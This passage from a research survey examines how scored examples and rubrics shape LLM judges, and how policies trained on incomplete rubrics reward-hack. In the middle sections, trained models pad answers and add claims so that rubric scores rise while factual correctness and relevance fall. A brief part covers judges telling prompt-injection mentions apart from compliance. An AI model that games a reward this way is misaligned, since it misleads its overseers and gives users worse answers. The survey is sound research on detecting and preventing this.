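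Example B's low score of 2 for the match between schema and code is questionable. According to the explanation, it gets this score because the schema does not warn users that the tool handles only quadratics, but the schema gives the function's name as `solve_quadratic_equation`.

### What a scored counterexample could do

A counterexample could help a judge in four ways. Suppose the company shows its support judge a warm, well-written reply scored 0, with the reason "no ticket number".

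The reason states the fault, which gives the judge a rule that the rest of the prompt may have left out. The reply shows what the fault looks like, which helps if, say, it quotes an order number that a judge might mistake for a ticket number. The score shows how serious the fault is, since a 0 means that nothing else in the reply can make up for the missing number. Because the reply is otherwise good, the example also shows that a polished reply can still be poor.

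Specifying how much a fault should lower the score may matter as much as naming the fault. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes reported an error in its explanation without lowering the score. Separating polish from quality addresses a different weakness. Hu and colleagues found that one kind of fault affected their judges' scores for unrelated qualities.

SMITH's examples suit this last purpose. Across Examples B and C and the prompt's one good example, overall quality has a correlation of 0.93 with correctness but only 0.19 with clarity. A judge that imitates these scores would therefore give much more weight to correctness than to clarity. Three examples are few, but a prompt writer can choose them deliberately.

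Example B cannot show whether a counterexample makes up for an omitted rule, because the rule is already in the prompt. The instructions before the example say that handling only part of the task is a fault, and they give a quadratic solver for a general polynomial task as an instance. The rule isn't one of the structural verifier's hard constraints, because the verifier checks names and parameters, not whether the method can solve the task. Tam and colleagues did not separately test the two counterexamples they added in their repair.

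The written reason is important because a score alone is ambiguous. Suppose a prompt shows one reply scored 8 and another scored 0, and the second differs in five ways: it has no ticket number, no greeting, longer sentences, a different sign-off and an apology. Any combination of one or more of these differences could explain the 0, which makes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations. A prompt writer can remove the ambiguity by stating the reason, or by showing two replies that are identical except that one lacks the ticket number.

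### Scored examples for human graders

Organisations that rely on human graders have used the same idea for decades. Exam boards give markers anchor essays that senior markers have already scored, often with notes explaining each mark. Employers use behaviourally anchored rating scales, which describe a specific behaviour for each point on the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch include such behavioural anchors among the rubric-writing principles that their grading framework takes from educational measurement.

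Frame-of-reference training goes further by having raters score sample performances, compare their scores with experts' and discuss the differences. Meta-analyses have found that this training makes ratings more accurate on average, which is encouraging for scored examples in general. But the human raters practise and receive feedback, whereas a judge only reads the examples in its prompt, so anchor essays are the closer parallel.

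### Reference answers with a score and no reason

Lail and Markham (2026) ran the largest of the tests on language models, in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored each response separately, from 1 to 10, and succeeded only if the correct response scored higher than all three others.

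Before each question, they showed GPT-5.4 another question with a correct response ("high"), a rejected response ("low") or one of each, along with the score for each response shown. In another version, the example came from a different category of question. They also tested a one-sentence criterion for each category, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the judge succeeded.

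| Added to the prompt | One score per response | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| High reference | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Low reference | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| High and low references | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Reference from another category | 72.4 | 81.7 |
| Criterion | 74.7 | 83.6 |
| Criterion and low reference | not reported | 82.6 |

With a single score per response, the low reference helped most, raising the judge's accuracy by 2.1 points. Lail and Markham suggest that it may be easier for a judge to tell a response apart from a known bad one than to match it to a good one. But the low reference beat the high one by only 1.4 points, and the judge's accuracy without a reference has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. When they averaged eight scores, the references made almost no difference, and the high reference lowered accuracy by half a point.

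The criterion added 3.0 points with one score and 2.1 with eight. For this judge, one sentence about what mattered helped more than a scored example. It also cost slightly less, because a scored example adds a full question and response to the prompt.

These references were much weaker than SMITH's counterexamples. They had no written reasons, and GPT-5.4 produced the scores itself, so a rejected response could carry a high score if the judge had overlooked its fault. The researchers also picked the references at random instead of choosing them to illustrate a particular fault. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether seeing a scored response makes a judge more consistent, but it provides little evidence about whether a chosen counterexample with a reason can teach a rule.

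The reference from another category raised accuracy as much as the high-scored reference from the same category, so the improvement probably came from showing the judge the scale in use. This is clearest on the mathematics questions, where a reference from outside mathematics raised accuracy from 61.2% to 68.0%, while a low-scored mathematics reference raised it to 65.6%. With only 183 mathematics questions, the difference between 68.0% and 65.6% could be chance.

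The scoring rule may also favour anything that spreads scores out. Without additions to the prompt, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie. If those were all ties for first place, a wrong response won outright on 7.9% of questions. With the criterion, ties fell to 17.4%, but wrong responses still won outright on 7.9% of questions. The criterion's gain on single scores therefore equals the fall in ties. A reference could raise accuracy in the same way if it led the judge to give 7 and 8 instead of 8 and 8, without helping it recognise any new kind of fault.

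One category, with 159 questions, is closer to hard constraints because the user's instructions set precise requirements, such as a format. With eight scores averaged, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 44.7% of these questions with no addition, 46.9% with the low reference, 48.8% with the criterion and 52.5% with both. Adding an example to a stated rule may have helped here, although the gain over the criterion alone is about six questions and the margin of error is about 8 points. Over all categories, adding the reference to the criterion lowered accuracy by one point. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 79.2%, the same as with no addition.

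### Several examples for each criterion

Other researchers gave judges several graded examples of the criterion they had to apply. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested how well four small models judged whether chatbot replies complied with regulatory requirements on matters such as privacy and transparency. For each case the judge answered four yes-or-no questions, and Dussert counted how often its answers matched her own annotations. She then added five annotated examples per criterion to the prompt.

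| Judge | Agreement without examples | Change with examples, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | +11.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | +8.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | −0.2 |

Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in Qwen's total. Its agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that try to take over a chatbot) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. Dussert attributes such losses to anchoring in context-sensitive models.

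The gain on prompt injection is the best sign in these studies that examples can show a judge what a fault looks like. Small judges tended to confuse a reply that mentions an injection attempt with one that obeys it. A chatbot that tells a user it cannot reveal its secret instructions is mentioning the attack but commits no fault. An example makes that distinction easy to see. Dussert writes elsewhere in the paper that changes to the prompt alone do not solve this confusion. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of 43.7 points, unless she means that some judges remain confused.

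Mistral's gain may simply come from answering "violation" more often after seeing examples that include violations, without getting better at recognising them. Without examples, its agreement on each of the five criteria was exactly the same when Dussert put the four questions in three different orders. A judge that gave the same answer to nearly everything would produce that pattern, and Dussert found that small models tend to answer "compliant" by default.

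All these figures are imprecise. The test with examples covers 44 cases, fewer than ten per criterion on average, while the original test covered 49. Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at about 15 points, or nearer 30 if the four answers about one case tend to be right or wrong together. Qwen's loss on human oversight is about as large as that wider margin. It is also unclear whether the examples were independent of the test cases. Setting aside 25 of the 49 cases as examples would have left only 24 to test. Since 44 were tested, either the examples came from elsewhere or changed from case to case, or the judges saw the answers to some of their test cases.

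Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test on university chemistry exams. Gemini 3 Flash decided whether students' answers met criteria that human graders had already applied. Its accuracy was 78.0% without examples and 80.7% with five graded answers in the prompt. Across 819 decisions, the examples corrected 54 wrong ones and made 32 correct ones wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch do not claim statistical significance, because each student's answer accounts for several decisions and the 86 changes are therefore not independent. If they were, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 2% of the time. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained on most of the graded answers reached 86.8%, so five examples gave the judge only part of what can be learned from graded answers.

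In this test and in Dussert's, the judge answered yes-or-no questions stated in its prompt, so the examples could not have supplied an omitted rule or shown how many points to deduct. Any gain must have come from showing the judge what meets a criterion or from changing how strict it was in general.

A third experiment found little benefit from graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch removed three of them from their prompts for assessing chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano, and rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Out of 480 decisions, that is about 3, 13 and 10. They ran each version once, so random variation could account for all three changes. Llama's result tells us little because its agreement with the correct labels was no better than chance with or without the examples.

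### Using more of the scale

Scored examples can change how widely a judge spreads its scores without bringing its ranking of answers much closer to people's. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured both effects in judges scoring medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They compared the standard deviation of each judge's scores with that of human scores, and calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

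| Judges | Spread relative to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three models without examples | 0.32 | 0.081 |
| The same models with examples | 0.62 | 0.122 |
| The same models after training on human scores | 1.07 | 0.129 |
| One trained model with human-scored examples | 0.63 | 0.184 |

Adding scored examples almost doubled the spread. The correlation rose by 0.04, which is small given that the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.05 for 405 answers. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the angle between judges' and humans' scores across all the criteria, where 90° means no relation, and found 87.7° without examples and 88.3° with them.

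The last row describes demonstration-anchored calibration, in which a model already trained on human scores also sees human-scored examples when it grades. It has the highest correlation in the table, but the row covers only one judge, while the others are averages of three. Its advantage could come from the examples, the training or the choice of model. Even a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in human scores.

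For a hard constraint, a wider spread of scores may be useful in itself. A judge that gives every support reply between 6 and 8 cannot take off more than two points for a missing ticket number, even if it always notices. An example with a score of 0 shows the judge that it can use the bottom of the scale, but the judge also has to give those low scores to the replies that break the constraint.

### Anchoring, copying and neglect

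A scored example may pull all the judge's scores towards its own. If a counterexample makes the judge one point stricter with every reply, a company that accepts only replies scoring 7 or more will reject some good ones. The same shift does no harm in training that subtracts the group's average score, because the average also falls by one point. Balancing passing and failing examples, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, should reduce this risk, and so should showing a good reply next to the counterexample.

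A judge could also learn to penalise the wrong feature of an example. If the only counterexample in the support prompt concerns a refund, the judge may score replies about refunds more harshly. In training, the policy could then learn to avoid the subject. Using two example replies that differ only in the ticket number makes this mistake much less likely.

Example C could cause a problem of this kind. It gets 1 out of 5 for clarity partly because its function takes a single string, but the instructions that Tam and colleagues print for the policy require every function to take a single parameter named `question`, and the verifier enforces this. A judge that followed Example C closely would mark tools down for meeting the verifier's requirement. Prompt writers therefore have to check every score in an example, including scores for qualities the example was not meant to illustrate.

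The judge may also miss faults that have no example. When Doddapaneni and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to look for hallucination, it caught far fewer deleted facts than it had with a vaguer prompt. A vivid counterexample might have the same effect, or a stronger one. A company that adds a counterexample about ticket numbers should also retest its judge on false promises and missing answers. None of the studies of scored examples planted a fault that the examples did not cover, so the size of this risk is unknown.

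### Isolating what the example adds

The evidence best supports the idea that examples change how judges use the scale. A reference from another category helped as much as one from the same category, and examples widened the spread of scores much more than they improved rankings. Weaker evidence, mainly from the chemistry exams and Qwen's gain on prompt injection, suggests that examples show judges what a fault looks like. None of the studies varied how polished a counterexample was, so they cannot show whether Example B's contrast between tidy code and a wrong method matters.

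None of them gave a judge a counterexample to a rule that its prompt had previously omitted, either. Such an example would probably help, because the written reason for its score would state the rule. It is less clear whether it would help more than a plain sentence stating the rule. A sentence can also set the penalty, as in Tam and colleagues' repair, which tells the judge to give zero if the function is missing. A counterexample should therefore be compared with a prompt that already states both the rule and the penalty.

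An experimenter could separate the effects by testing planted violations under a series of prompts:

| Prompt | What it adds to the prompt in the row above |
|---|---|
| No mention of ticket numbers | – |
| "The reply must contain the ticket number." | The name of the fault |
| The same, plus "If it does not, give 0." | The cost |
| The same, plus a plain reply without a ticket number, scored 0 with the reason | What the fault looks like |
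| The same, but with a warm, well-written reply as the counterexample | The contrast between polish and quality |

A further prompt should state the rule and the penalty, then add a scored reply from an unrelated task. Lail and Markham's results suggest that almost any scored example can shift a judge's scores, and this control would measure that shift. With 200 pairs of original and damaged replies, the six prompts need 2,400 judge calls. The experimenter should also plant a second fault that no prompt mentions, to see whether the counterexample makes the judge overlook it.

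For ticket numbers, the sentence with the penalty would probably provide nearly all the benefit, because a judge given the rule can easily check whether a number is there. A counterexample helps more when the rule is hard to apply from its wording alone, such as a ban on "thin wrappers" in code.

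## What models learn when the rubric they are trained on is incomplete

A gap in the rubric matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. The policy loses no reward for a fault that the judge ignores, and if the fault helps the policy score higher on another criterion, training makes the fault more common.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. The paper compares four main runs, while the SMITH account covers only one, and it grades the results with stronger judges that were not used in training.

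### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

A judge misapplies the support rubric if it passes a reply that only mentions "your ticket" when a criterion requires the ticket number. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose verifier is an LLM judge, call this kind of error a "verifier failure". If a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to a reply with a false promise, the rubric has a gap, which they call a "rubric-design limitation".

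They find judge errors by comparing the judge's grades with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which grades the same answers on the same criteria. They find gaps in the rubric by comparing the panel's grades with and without it.

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong).

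| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel's majority | Criteria credited against the majority | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

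The last column covers criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one 25 steps earlier. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, all three stronger judges rejected most of the newly credited criteria late in training. This share could rise partly because real improvements run out, leaving mostly errors among the new credits. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, where a different judge graded its answers. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near it.

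Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In about a third, the criterion asked for two things and the answer had only one. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. The strong judge made far fewer errors than the weak one, but its errors were split among the types in nearly the same proportions.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether LLM judges give credit for content that is missing from an answer. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting whatever satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the answers may have lacked the required content from the start, which would inflate the first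 two percentages.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues concentrated on the medical run with the strong training judge to look for gaps in the rubric. The panel of three judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's to the same questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

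The counts below cover the 432 of the 500 prompts on which neither form of judging produced a tie. They give slightly different rates, 86.3% and 82.2%.

| | Original preferred without the rubric | Trained model preferred without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferred with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model preferred with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

On 70% of these prompts, training raised the rubric score and produced an answer that the panel otherwise considered worse. The opposite happened on only 2%.

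The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
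| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. They covered more of each question but contained more padding, digressions and mistakes. All three judges gave them lower overall ratings.

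Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller changes on HealthBench to its rubrics, which give more weight to things an answer should avoid. This weighting cannot explain the smaller falls in these ratings, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them. A simpler explanation may be that the answers also grew less on these questions, by a factor of 1.7.

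Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one reduced the fall in the overall rating from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. So the weak judge's errors apparently did more damage than the gaps in the rubric, although the two effects may not be additive. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

### Criteria that ask for more content

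The weighting of the rubrics may explain why these qualities got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, and 8.6% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. The table gives the largest categories of the first kind and both categories of the second.

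| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| No false or contradictory statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

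Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. A policy trained on such a list is rewarded for adding content but gets little reward for removing any. For example, the trained model met more than twice as many of the criteria for disclaimers, yet its safety rating fell slightly.

The theorem on omitted attributes also suggests this pattern, since extra facts make an answer less concise. Omission is only part of the problem, though, because some of these rubrics did forbid false statements but gave the rule too little weight. Gating would not help with either problem, because a simple program cannot check whether a medical answer is relevant or true.

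The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They followed the same questions through eight checkpoints and found that answers meeting more of the content criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). But any two quantities that rise during training will correlate in such data, whether or not one causes the other. A proper test would train two policies with the same questions and judge, but add criteria against padding and false claims to only one set of rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria as a next step.

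The number of content criteria an answer met had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the share of its claims that were wrong. So answers that met more of these criteria made more mistakes mainly because they made more claims.

### What the rubric-free judges were told

The rubric-free judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their prompt still defined all five qualities, told them to count false claims, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. The experiment therefore does not test Tam and colleagues' claim that a judge cannot penalise a failure it was not told to look for.

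The panel could recognise padding, digressions and errors in these answers, and scoring with the rubric largely prevented those faults from counting. This suggests adding a few general criteria about accuracy and padding to every rubric as an easy precaution. The panel's prompt gave the same instructions for every question, and these were enough to reverse most of its preferences.

The instruction to count errors also affects how far the factual correctness score falls. Under the prompt's scale, an answer with one or two minor errors gets 5 and an answer with three or four gets 3. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error and an answer with 60 has three, so tripling the length lowers the score by two points at the same error rate. A patient might well prefer the shorter answer, but someone who wanted a thorough survey might not.

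LLM judges that see no rubric can also disagree with each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared answers from before and after training on rubrics in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answers from before training.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
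| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other almost always preferred the original, so a single rubric-free judge cannot reliably measure whether training did harm. The medical result is better supported, since both judges here and all three in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the original model.

### Making critical criteria non-compensable

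*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation for the harm in medicine. When the score is a weighted sum, a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points by meeting easy, inessential criteria. The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, so meeting one criterion cannot compensate for failing another in the same group.

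With grouping, the reward for learning one criterion depends on how often the policy already meets the others. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Going from never meeting the fourth to always meeting it would add 1/4 of the group's weight in a weighted sum. With grouping, it adds 0.5³, or 1/8, on average. If the policy already meets each of the others 95% of the time, the same improvement adds about 0.86 of the group's weight.

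The paper tested this on Qwen3-4B with two measures. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
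| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 characters and met both criteria. Shorter answers alone did not solve the problem (see the third row of the table).

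The paper attributes the 28.1-point loss to the weighted sum, because changing the sum helped while the criteria stayed the same. This is only partly convincing, since grouping the same criteria recovered only 8.9 points, and missing criteria could still explain much of the rest. The result for a single overall score is also ambiguous. A judge giving one score can penalise padding that the criteria don't mention, so switching to a single score may change which faults count as well as how the verdicts combine.

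Grouping alone only limits exploitation of the listed criteria, while the failure clauses add missing ones. Each clause describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids its group whatever else the answer contains. With these clauses, the needless high-risk test that the weighted sum failed to penalise lowered the reward by 5.8 points. It is less clear that the clauses changed what the policy learned, because in training they raised appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

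ProRubric's policy also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward still sums credit across groups, so extra material still increases it. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

### Dropping random criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but removes a random 30% or 50% of its criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same question in a step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The policy can no longer rely on the same easy criterion at every step.

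They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from other benchmarks. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
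| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the late decline smaller but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have produced a model ten points better than the late average with dropout. Finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

This method adds no criteria, so a fault that the full rubric misses goes unpenalised at every step. *Rubric Dropout* also includes a proof that, before the program standardises the rewards, dropout changes only the scale of each answer's expected advantage. If a padded answer has an advantage under the full rubric, it therefore also has one on average under the random subsets.

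Dropping criteria at random has less effect when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy summary and the program drops each independently with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria as a block removes all three 50% of the time, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further.

### Repairing the rubric before training

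A team can also look for gaps before the policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion in a rubric but has a serious defect. For example, if the only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new wording. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

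The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from a single prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers.

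This method can add missing criteria and also sharpens vague ones. It may sharpen or replace criteria more often than it adds them, because on one set of questions the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. On a test that corrects for answer length, the repair raised a small Qwen2.5 model's win rate from 18.2% to 24.3%, but a Qwen3 model's only from 41.7% to 42.4%. The researchers did not directly measure whether the trained policies exploited fewer gaps in the rubrics. Their best evidence is that the advantage persisted after correcting for length and formatting, which policies often inflate to gain reward.

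An attacker given only the user's request cannot find an arbitrary rule such as the company's word limit, and the quality judge could not confirm that a response broke it. Giving both models the verifier's rules would solve this problem.

### Revising criteria while the policy trains

Some gaps in a rubric become visible only when the policy begins to exploit them. Fan and Yoon therefore use the policy's own answers to revise the rubric between stages of training. In one example, a criterion requires that the answer "considers the patient's location", and the policy earns credit by remarking that guidelines differ between regions. The revised criterion requires the answer to ask for the location. The system accepts a revision only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel and keeps the original meaning. The system also gives more weight to the types of criteria that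 the policy fails most often.

These revisions add no missing criteria, because the rules for accepting them forbid new requirements. Other parts of the reward do cover faults that the rubric may omit:

reward = min(rubric score, support) × (1 + quality) / 2.

Support measures whether the evidence backs the answer's claims as a whole, and quality is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that meets every criterion but is pure padding has a quality of 0 and keeps half its reward. Support and quality are general criteria of the kind the rubric-free judges used. Training also separately rewards answers from which a small model can recover the key facts.

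Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, the full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models. On HealthBench-Hard the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. Each result comes from one run. Fan and Yoon kept the quality factor in every version they compared, so they cannot tell how much it contributed.

The revised rubric helped little by itself. A new policy trained on its final version scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method, 10.6 for ordinary training and 8.8 for no training. The researchers suggest that criteria tuned to a policy's late mistakes may not suit a policy that is just starting training.

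OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, also changes the rubric during training by comparing pairs of answers. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the reasoning is that a rubric written in advance can miss failures that emerge only as the policy changes. Comparing answers can in principle lead to new criteria, but *Rubric Armor* objects that this depends on the answers available, which may not include any that exploit the rubric. Shan and Shao warn that changing the criteria and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. Comparisons also miss any fault that both answers share. If every reply runs over the word limit, comparing them will not suggest a criterion about length.

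## How often rubrics leave requirements out

Training a policy with an incomplete rubric can lead it to learn bad behavior, so it matters how many rubrics are incomplete. Researchers have compared rubrics with the tasks they were written for, which doesn't require training a model, and found omissions in about 40% of the rubrics in one sample and nearly all of those in another. These figures mostly concern requirements that a rubric's writer had to think of, so they may not apply to rules that a verifier already enforces.

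### What RIFT counts as a missing criterion

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways rubrics go wrong, using 85 rubrics from five collections. People wrote the rubrics in *AdvancedIF* and ResearchRubrics, and language models wrote those in WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics (a different project from Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric*).

Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of some of the rubrics, and GPT-5.2 turned these into a draft list of failures. The experts then labelled the rubrics using the list, noted any problems it did not cover, and revised it. They did this four times with new rubrics, until nobody found a new kind of failure. The final list has eight kinds, including subjective wording, redundant criteria and criteria that bundle several requirements together.

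A rubric has "missing criteria" if the user's request implies an essential, checkable requirement that no criterion lets a grader assess. Annotators list the request's main requirements and look for a criterion that covers each one. If a criterion exists but is vague, they use the label for subjective wording instead. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric gives 10 points for a professional tone and 5 for grammar and spelling. A polite 400-word email with no subject line could get all 15 points.

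A missing criterion in this sense differs slightly from an omitted constraint because the judge usually sees the user's request as well as the rubric. A holistic judge might therefore still penalise the 400-word email. RIFT also doesn't count rules that exist only in a verifier. If a customer doesn't mention length, a support rubric without the company's 100-word limit is complete by RIFT's definition. Adding the limit might even make the rubric "misaligned or rigid", RIFT's label for strict requirements that the request neither states nor reasonably implies.

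### How many rubrics had missing criteria

The table shows the percentage of rubrics with each of five failures.

| Failure | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criteria | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2 | 20.0 |
| Subjective wording | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Bundled requirements | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Easy to exploit | 0.0 | 13.3 |

The percentages fit groups of 19 and 30 rubrics, so the first row probably represents 9 of the 19 and 11 of the 30. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The sample suggests that about two in five rubrics lack an essential criterion, whoever wrote them, but it is too small to show whether people or models omit more.

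Two annotators agreed 86.7% of the time on whether a rubric had missing criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69. That is respectable, but it may be based on only ten rubrics. The agreement rates for all eight failures are 80.0%, 86.7% or 93.3%, which three annotators would produce if they disagreed on three, two or one of ten rubrics.

### Detecting missing criteria automatically

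Qi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the definitions, with examples, and had it label 50 new rubrics. For missing criteria its F1 score was 0.686. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged rubrics that really are incomplete) with recall (the share of incomplete rubrics that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The 49 rubrics in the table probably come from this test set. If so, GPT-5.2 found 12 of the 20 incomplete ones and wrongly flagged 3 complete ones. A team could use GPT-5.2 to find some gaps, but a rubric it doesn't flag may still be incomplete.

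Three indirect signals that Qi and colleagues tested did worse: disagreement among judges, weaker judges' departures from a stronger judge, and the variance of the scores. Their F1 scores were between 0.567 and 0.585, and flagging every rubric would give about 0.58, so the signals were almost useless for detecting missing criteria.

In a later version of the paper, Qi and colleagues deleted half of the criteria from 60 rubrics, an average of 7.3 per rubric. Ratings of how necessary and relevant the remaining criteria were did not change significantly. The number of criteria fell, but an auditor without the original rubric would not know that. A measure of how representative the rubric was fell slightly, but it fell by the same amount when they made criteria too rigid instead of deleting them. Checking a rubric's criteria one by one can therefore show that each is sound without revealing that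 half are missing. To find omissions, an auditor needs a separate list of what the rubric should cover.

### Omissions in medical benchmarks

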